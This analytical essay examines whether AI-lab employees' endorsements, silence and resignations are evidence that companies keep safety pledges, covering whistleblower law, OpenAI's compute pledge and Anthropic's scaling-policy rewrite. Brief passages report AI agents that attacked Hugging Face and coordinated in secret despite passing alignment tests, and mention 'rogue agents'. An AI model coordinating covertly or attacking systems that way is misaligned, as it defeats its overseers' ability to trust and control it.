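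Softening findings can make a clean report much weaker evidence for outsiders. Suppose reviewers have an 80% chance of noticing that a company has broken its framework, and the finding must pass through three layers of management before publication. If nobody softens it, the company gets a clean report 20% of the time. If a company that has complied always gets one, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises an outsider's estimate that the company complied from 50% to 83%. But if each layer passes the finding on with probability 0.7, only about 34% of findings survive, and a company that has broken its framework gets a clean report about 73% of the time. A clean report then raises the estimate from 50% to only 58%.

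### What Anthropic's policy fixes

Anthropic's framework, in the version Stelling and colleagues assessed, addressed some of these problems with an anonymous reporting channel, a ban on retaliation and a promise not to let non-disparagement agreements deter safety criticism.

The promise about non-disparagement agreements helps outsiders most, because they can again learn something from former staff's silence. The anonymous channel mainly helps managers and directors, since outsiders don't see the reports.

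The ban on retaliation is itself a pledge, and a breach is hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that remaining staff draw their own conclusions.

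None of these rules affects the incentive that comes from holding shares. They also do not help an employee who declines to endorse the company, because she has not reported a breach.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, turned some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers break the law if they don't follow their safety frameworks or if they make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If a safety engineer has good reason to believe that her company skipped a test its framework requires and told the public it had run it, she can report this to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the first time employees have had legal protection for correcting what companies say about their safety frameworks, though only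 if they go to the authorities.

If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule addresses the problem Sayidali and colleagues describe, because the company has the records and must use them to justify the firing.

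An employee has less protection if she thinks a model is dangerous but no rule has been broken. The law then covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that LawAI considers ill-defined. They must reasonably believe that a "catastrophic risk" poses a specific and substantial danger. The term means a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

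Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This is part of what the signatories of *Right to Warn* asked for. But SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist, and according to LawAI it leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee who sues can also win damages.

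From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on employee reports. These will give outsiders their first official count of such complaints, but a low number will be as hard to interpret as a lack of leaks.

Federal law has no equivalent. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government of the danger before the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley also wants to counter the chilling effect of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements.

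The bill has supporters in both parties but has moved slowly. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one of the responsible committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and that Democrats will then control both chambers.

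Congress could also change what California has done. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, was still waiting for a hearing in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of one of its backers. Employees in California might then have to rely on whatever whistleblower protections Congress chose to include.

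## Dissent and resignation

Criticism from staff is often stronger evidence than praise, because critics risk their jobs, shares and friendships, while praise often earns employees at least their managers' goodwill.

Criticism loses this advantage when the critic has something to gain from it, such as a job at a rival, or has a grievance after being fired. A departing researcher's criticism is evidence of a breach if she says that the company broke a promise, but not if she says only that she no longer trusts its leaders or that the promise is too weak for the danger even if the company keeps it.

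### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the team's work over the next four years. Leike vouched for the pledge himself, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

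Ten months later he resigned. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* reports that he also said the leaders had not given his team enough resources or say over the company's work. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips used to train and run models.

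These reports don't quite establish that OpenAI broke the pledge, because its wording was loose. The company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not of everything it would use later. Suppose it had secured 100 units and so promised 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over the four years, and 20 units would be only 1.3% of that. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done outside the Superalignment team.

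daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. In the invented example, an even schedule would have given alignment work 5% in the first year, so 1–2% would be well behind schedule without yet being a breach. The refused requests are more damaging than the percentage. A company that meant to catch up later would have had little reason to keep refusing the team that was supposed to use the compute, or to close it.

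Leike was very well placed to know what his team had asked for and received. In 2023 he was predicting that a promise that benefited his own team would be kept, whereas in his 2024 criticism he was describing what had happened. He may have been equally sincere both times. It is less clear what he gave up by leaving, and going on to work for Anthropic, a rival, probably reduced the loss. But the sources who spoke to Fortune support his complaint about resources.

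OpenAI did little to rebut Leike. Palazzolo wrote that Altman "didn't take the bait" and thanked Leike for his contributions, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. Goldman (2024), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the company dissolved the team and folded its work into other research.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have banned him from criticizing the company, although he expected this to cost him vested shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. The following month, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity, so he may have kept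 the shares.

His refusal was still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. Someone with no criticism to make could have signed and kept the shares, so his refusal is strong evidence that his distrust was sincere. But he objected to the company's judgment in general, so outsiders learned less from it about whether OpenAI had kept any particular pledge.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI two months earlier, was more specific. He told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had "lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI". According to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, he also testified that for long periods, security flaws would have let employees bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim bears directly on OpenAI's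 2023 promise to the White House to protect model weights, though some of those periods may have come before the promise. Other employees or an auditor could check the claim, and Saunders would be in serious trouble if he had lied about it to the Senate.

Kokotajlo testified again at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, this time under subpoena. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports his warning that the industry might think it had solved the safety problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". He pointed to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had reasonable scores on tests of their alignment (whether they act as their makers intend) but still coordinated in secret. He had left OpenAI more than two years before the attack, so on this point he was interpreting the company's disclosures as a well-informed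 outsider.

Current staff testified too. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that no chance of catastrophe, whether 1% or 20%, was acceptable. She added that the commitment to safety was what mattered, and that OpenAI had one. She was there to speak for the company, which would have wanted her to say this whether or not it was true, so her assurance is little evidence of that commitment. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, did not attend despite a subpoena.

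### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". He was disputing the broad claim that a company can race to build superintelligence and still do it safely, rather than a particular pledge.

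He gave up much more by resigning than by signing, which his own chief executive had also done. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that none of his shares would vest until he had been there for six. If they vested evenly over four years, he could have secured an eighth of them by staying two more months. Someone who mainly wanted publicity or a better job would probably have waited. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with researchers who left after years, with their shares secured. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he also said he was leaving the industry, which could cost him far more than his Anthropic shares.

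Giving up money made Coxon more believable, but he didn't claim that Anthropic had broken a promise. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He considered its efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. An outsider who believes him should therefore become more confident that Anthropic means its safety pledges and less confident that it can keep them.

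He warned more specifically at the October hearing that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". He had worked with this code himself, so this claim is better evidence about the companies' conduct than his estimate that humanity will probably lose control of AI. But he spent four months in one part of Anthropic, so he would not have seen how carefully every team checks its code.

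Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but wrote, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His admission may be better evidence than the resignation because he leads the relevant work, still has a job to lose, and said something his employer would find awkward. A company could use warnings about extinction to advertise how powerful its models are, but admitting that it has no plan does little to promote it.

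Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry's pace. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports both these remarks and Coxon's original statement that neither company was acting responsibly, which Amodei left out. A week after resigning, Coxon criticised Anthropic's leaders directly, saying that they had largely started the latest race to build self-improving AI because they believed the race was inevitable, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), which relays Business Insider.

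### Alex Turner and the weapons pledge

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he cites a written pledge the company made in 2018 not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He writes that senior employees, including chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, made the same pledge. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the ban on weapons from Google's AI principles, then said in an interview that nothing had changed about those principles.

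Both the old principles and the new ones were public, so outsiders could see much of this without Turner. His resignation added an account of what happened when staff tried to hold the company to its word. He organised a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed it, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the shorter account he posted as turntrout. He also sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy staff, who had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner learned of the deal late one night from a Signal group.

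Turner lost his income and has not joined another AI company. His account is one-sided, but it names people and documents, so Google could contradict it in detail if it were false. However, he relies on reports for the contract's terms and only guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean had publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and may have objected privately without Turner knowing.

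Turner thinks people who sign a pledge and then see their company act against it should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or quit. If they stay and say nothing, he argues, "the next commitment they make is worth less." Likewise, an employee who vouches for a safety framework and stays silent when the company breaks it gives outsiders a good reason to ignore her next endorsement.

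### Why departures are hard to count

Some departures are simply moves to a rival. Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, and days later John Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes both as part of a contest for talent. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind staff had many other reasons to leave that year, including delayed models and the dispute over defence contracts. Someone who leaves for several reasons may emphasise the most honourable one.

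Other departures reveal too little. Some researchers who leave because they find their company careless never criticise it in public. They may simply find the work unpleasant or expect to do better research elsewhere. Others distrust the leaders without objecting to any particular safety policy. Outsiders can learn more from someone who leaves after checking the facts and raising a specific objection inside the company, as Turner did.

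Safety staff also leave through ordinary turnover. If 60 people work on safety and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year for reasons unrelated to any pledge, nine will leave in an average year, and twelve or more will leave in nearly one year in five. News reports of twelve departures could therefore be about a company that keeps its word. It would be fairer to compare the safety team's turnover with that of similar technical teams at the same company, since rivals' salaries attract people from all of them.

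Public attention is a poor guide to which departures matter. By 13 September Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Yet Leike's departure was stronger evidence about a specific pledge, because he had run the team that was promised the compute, while Coxon had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic. Coxon may have drawn more attention because he predicted extinction and because people were already worried after the summer's hacking incidents.

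### Whether worried staff should stay or leave

People who work on AI safety disagree about what an employee should do if she concludes that her company is careless. The argument for staying considers a company that talks about risk but does little about it, and that has perhaps ten employees who take it seriously. They can't stop a launch, but they could monitor how colleagues use models inside the company, collect evidence that a model misbehaves, and research ways to make later models safer. If their measures need few resources and don't get in the way, managers may find it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Each of the ten also makes more difference there than she would at a company with hundreds of safety staff, so leaving a careless company may do more harm than leaving a careful one.

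Sceptics reply that almost every useful safety measure makes someone else's work harder, and that staff at a fast-growing company struggle to find out what other teams are doing. They also doubt that the ten would get enough compute. Ten researchers out of 1,000 might hope for 1% of the company's compute, but a company that cares little about their subject might give them a third of that. OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused requests from Leike's team even though it had a public pledge and the company's chief scientist as co-leader. Turner thinks the Pentagon deal settles the question for Google, and asks when concerned staff would win a binding restriction if they could not win one there.

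Leike ended his posts by urging OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture and told them, "I am counting on you." He did not tell them to resign too. His advice makes sense if most of them had more influence than he did, or if OpenAI would have been worse without them. It also makes it harder to assume that those who stayed were satisfied.

People also disagree about how openly safety researchers who stay should speak. Some argue that those who would prefer a worldwide halt to the AI race should say so publicly. Politicians can't easily tell whether the danger is real, they argue, and an insider who calls for everyone to stop, including her own company, would help them see that it is. Calm interviews about promising research could leave the opposite impression. They think that if a company won't let her say what she believes, she should leave and give that as her reason.

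Some researchers at the developers disagree. Many don't favour a ban or think governments could run one well. Others fear that a public statement would cost them influence inside the company, where a well-argued memo might achieve more. They also doubt that a few more voices would matter when famous scientists have already warned about extinction. More than a thousand employees later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so many will publicly back a milder request that their employers are willing to support.

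Even those who defend discretion accept that someone who represents a large company in an interview won't fully speak her mind, and that listeners should allow for this. Coxon made a similar claim about people more senior than himself. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Outsiders should therefore be cautious about treating a calm public statement as evidence that its author trusts the company's pledges.

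### When nobody objects

Reports that OpenAI had refused its Superalignment team the promised compute appeared in May 2024, ten months after the pledge and only after both of the team's leaders had left. Until then, an outsider who took the lack of public dissent as a sign that OpenAI was keeping its promise would have been misled.

Silence is stronger evidence that a company is keeping its safety pledge when many people would know about a breach. Suppose that each person who knew of one would speak out with probability 0.1, and that nobody would make a false accusation. If five people would know, all five would stay silent about 59% of the time, so an outsider who initially thought it 50% likely that the company was keeping its pledge should raise that estimate to only 63%. If fifty would know and each decided independently, silence would raise the estimate to more than 99%. But colleagues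 face the same contracts and managers, so their decisions may not be independent. If there were a one in three chance that something kept all fifty quiet, the estimate would reach only 75%.

Firings can discourage a whole workforce from speaking out. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. At the New York hearing, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Even if the firings were justified, outsiders should give the remaining staff's silence less weight.

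One of the bills before the council would let whistleblowers receive part of any fine a company pays for breaking the law. This would give people who know of a violation a reason to report it, without rewarding accusations that never lead to a fine. Outsiders could then treat employees' silence as slightly stronger evidence that a company is obeying the law. The bill would do less for promises that no law requires a company to keep, like the one OpenAI made to the Superalignment team.

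## What Anthropic's staff said about its scaling policy, and what happened to it

Assurances from Anthropic's staff misled outsiders about a safety pledge, as the silence of OpenAI's staff did. Employees told outsiders that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Much of the record is in writing, so outsiders can compare what staff said with what the policy allowed and what the company later did.

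### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and act alone. Anthropic would have to make the weights hard to steal before training such a model, and could release it only if experts tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before it trained a level 3 model.

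The policy's central promise was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level it was reaching. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, described this commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, and would set the tests to trigger early. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

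The 2023 policy gave Anthropic little room to use its rivals' behaviour to justify weaker safeguards. In a footnote, the company wrote that it might lower a model's safety level if defences improved, but that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy did make an exception for an extreme emergency. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

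The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic designed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, but it set no limit on what the board could change. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the changes.

### Amendments before 2026

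Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the second version said Anthropic "might lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little extra risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The new version also doubled the interval between full tests to six months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of changes that its most recent tests had run three days late under the old rule.

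The company still presented the policy as a firm promise. The March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In May, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

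### What employees told outsiders

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic research leader who later agreed with Jacob Coxon, gave the clearest written assurance. A critic had complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that it was hard to take the critic seriously, and wrote, "The conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear." He pointed to the sentence about pausing, which Anthropic had printed in bold. He also said there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force the company to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk, set up a prediction market on whether that would happen, and by April 2026 traders put the chance at about zero.

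Habryka also reports private assurances. He had been challenging Anthropic employees over what he saw as an earlier promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Many of them denied that the company had broken any such promise. They said the policy was different because it was explicit, and that he should hold Anthropic accountable to it. He writes that "on more than a dozen occasions" they told him that the policy "binds them to a mast", an allusion to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not act on the Sirens' song. He says employees also told him that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and that they were ready to pause if it could not.

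Ruben Bloom gives a similar account. He writes that in 2022, Anthropic employees justified their part in the AI race by telling him that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When the company abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became the new reason to trust it.

Another critic, a commenter who writes as aysja, argued that many people had relied on the promise to pause, including when "making career decisions", but did not name any of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI policy, suggested that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

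Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, publicly answered these points, thezvi reports. He expected some staff had dismissed critics in this way. He thought the policy had played some part in recruitment, though less than the talk about not pushing the frontier. He disagreed about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped governments would copy the commitments into law once companies had shown that they worked.

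### Version 3.0

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most for the most capable models. If AI could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to show that even leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its model. Anthropic itself promises research projects that might lead to security that strong.

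The rewritten policy still promises to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Both promises depend on evidence that Anthropic may never have. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, and that he expects these promises to do little good or harm.

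The company also added new ways for outsiders to follow its work:

- A **Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals, which Anthropic (2026) says are not "hard commitments". The company will openly grade its own progress.
- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, cover all of its public models and some that it uses only internally.
- **Outside reviewers** must examine a Risk Report if it covers one of the most capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Another outside party will check roughly once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

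Anthropic also promised to show the complete Risk Reports to most of its staff, who will be able to compare them with the published versions. They could then vouch for something they had read themselves, or report a misleading omission under the company's anti-retaliation policy.

Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the general promise to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It accepted that this had not yet happened. It had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. That left it with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, and American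 politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it said some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the old policy badly designed. He had helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He saw no way to protect model weights from state-backed hackers in time without pausing, possibly for years, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He expected outsiders to see a pause by Anthropic alone as a false alarm. His wife is Anthropic's president, so he has an interest in the change, but critics can check some of his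 reasoning against RAND's report.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case identifying the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. The old policy therefore probably would not have required an immediate pause, though its higher thresholds might soon have required one.

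Anthropic amended the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In version 3.2 it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in version 3.3 it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to its own log, none of these changes restored the general promise to pause.

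### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic did not violate the text of its policy by rewriting it, because the board had the power to make changes and the company publicly announced the new version. By Anthropic's account, the circumstances that would have required a pause had not arisen before the company withdrew its promise to pause, so the promise was never tested.

Anthropic had already acted on another part of the policy. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate on these protections, and he thinks the policy led them to prioritize the work. Employees who told outsiders that the policy would change how the company behaved were right to that extent.

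Karnofsky argues that revision was always foreseen. He thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt, and says he would never have agreed that only the details would change. He also writes that Anthropic always said it might drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones. This fits the clause on rivals that thezvi quotes from the second version better than it fits the 2023 emergency clause, which was about an actor such as a rogue state. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental. Aysja persuasively objects that people who knew the policy would evolve could reasonably have expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards without giving up the pause.

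Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Outsiders had good reason to think so even without speaking to any employee, because Anthropic had used the words "commit" and "binding" in the policy and had drawn the British government's attention to the pause. The company followed its procedure for changing the policy, but it had led people to expect more than that procedure could guarantee.

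Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should answer for having published it. Thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced a decision, and wrote, "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later."

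Outsiders could still have learned about the change sooner. According to Thomas, staff across the company could follow early discussion of a similar approach from January 2025, and many could read drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. The following month, Anthropic published version 2.1, which described a public commitment. So for about a year, an employee could have known that colleagues were reconsidering the promise, while outsiders had only the published policy.

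### How far to trust memories of private talks

Karnofsky responded to the accounts of private assurances by asking "who promised what" and who had made important plans on that basis. He guessed that there was some truth in the accounts, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen and could not recall such a conversation himself. His not recalling one is only weak evidence against the accounts, because he was not on Anthropic's staff in 2023 and, according to Habryka, was always clear that the policy was a weaker commitment.

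Habryka's account has several weaknesses. He is a critic of the company, he was recalling conversations held over several years, and he did not publish names or dates. More than a dozen occasions could involve fewer than a dozen people, and colleagues who share arguments do not provide independent evidence. He was also confronting employees about what he saw as an earlier broken promise, so he probably heard more from those inclined to defend the company. Karnofsky had used the phrase about the mast in the post Habryka was answering, so employees may not have used those words.

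The gist of his account is better supported than its exact wording. Bloom remembers similar conversations, and Hubinger's comment is in writing. Thomas's testimony is stronger still, because it is an admission by an employee. He wrote that Anthropic and many of its employees had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" in 2023 and 2024 than the new policy reflects. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement", and he counted himself among those responsible. Outsiders can be fairly confident that several employees described the policy as firmer than it turned out to be, but they can't tell from these accounts how many did so or how many people changed their careers because of it.

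A smaller dispute shows that private statements can be more reliable evidence when several people heard them. After the rewrite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy and asked for credit for having called it empty. A sceptical reader searched for a published prediction and found none. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions at a 2024 event to about 30 people, including Anthropic staff. The sceptic was willing to accept this if several of them confirmed it, but noted that ten witnesses would remember a two-year-old conversation in ten slightly different ways. When an employee gives an assurance privately to one person, usually nobody else can confirm it.

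Even a written assurance can be hard to interpret. Hubinger says he was only answering the claim that the policy did not state when Anthropic would pause, and never meant that the conditions could not change. Thomas agrees that critics took his comment out of context, but Habryka and thezvi are unconvinced. Hubinger described the policy's text correctly, but the critic had asked when the company "would actually pause", which depends on its future conduct as well as its current policy. Hubinger rebuked him for asking.

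### Why the assurances failed

One explanation is that some employees were insincere. Habryka points out that they benefited from the policy's reputation, which made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people who worried about AI, and that many of them are now very rich. He also doubts that senior staff could have been deceived, since they helped draft the policy. These are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that anyone lied. Hubinger publicly predicted, under his own name, that the policy might well force a pause, which would have been risky if he had expected Anthropic to drop that commitment. Some employees' later conduct also suggests they were sincere. Thomas criticised his own statements when he could have kept quiet, and Hubinger said after the rewrite that people should now put less faith in such policies.

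Some employees may have been mistaken about what the policy required. Karnofsky describes confusion inside the company about level 3 security. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought the standard was lower. Thomas writes that the early versions did not explain what a "commitment" was or how to read one in a document that the company expected to amend. Before the rewrite, one outside researcher warned that the policy required a pause only until Anthropic changed it, and suspected that many employees had not thought about this. The researcher wanted the company's leaders to tell staff how likely they were to abandon the commitments if staying competitive required it. Employees who knew the answer could have given outsiders a much more useful assurance.

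Most employees also had no power to keep the promise in place. Under the 2023 rules the board decided whether to change it, and under the new ones the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes for the board to approve. A researcher could sincerely intend to stop work if the safeguards were not ready and still have no vote on whether the company kept the rule. California's SB 53 would not have stopped the board either, because it requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, and Anthropic now covers such legal requirements in separate documents.

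Assurances about compliance are less useful when the policy itself may be amended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff convince an outsider that Anthropic is 95% likely to follow whatever policy is in force. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the rule on pausing will still exist when a model triggers it, the chance that the rule leads to a pause is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. Even complete confidence in the company's compliance would raise this only to 40%. To raise her estimate further, she would need evidence about the board and the competition it expects to face, which most employees are poorly placed to provide.

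Overstatement probably best explains most of the assurances. Employees knew what the policy required and believed their colleagues took it seriously, so they made promises about a decision that other people would make. This would also explain why the assurances were more accurate about the level 3 protections, which many of the staff were helping to build, than about a pause, which the company had never had to make.

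### What employees have said since

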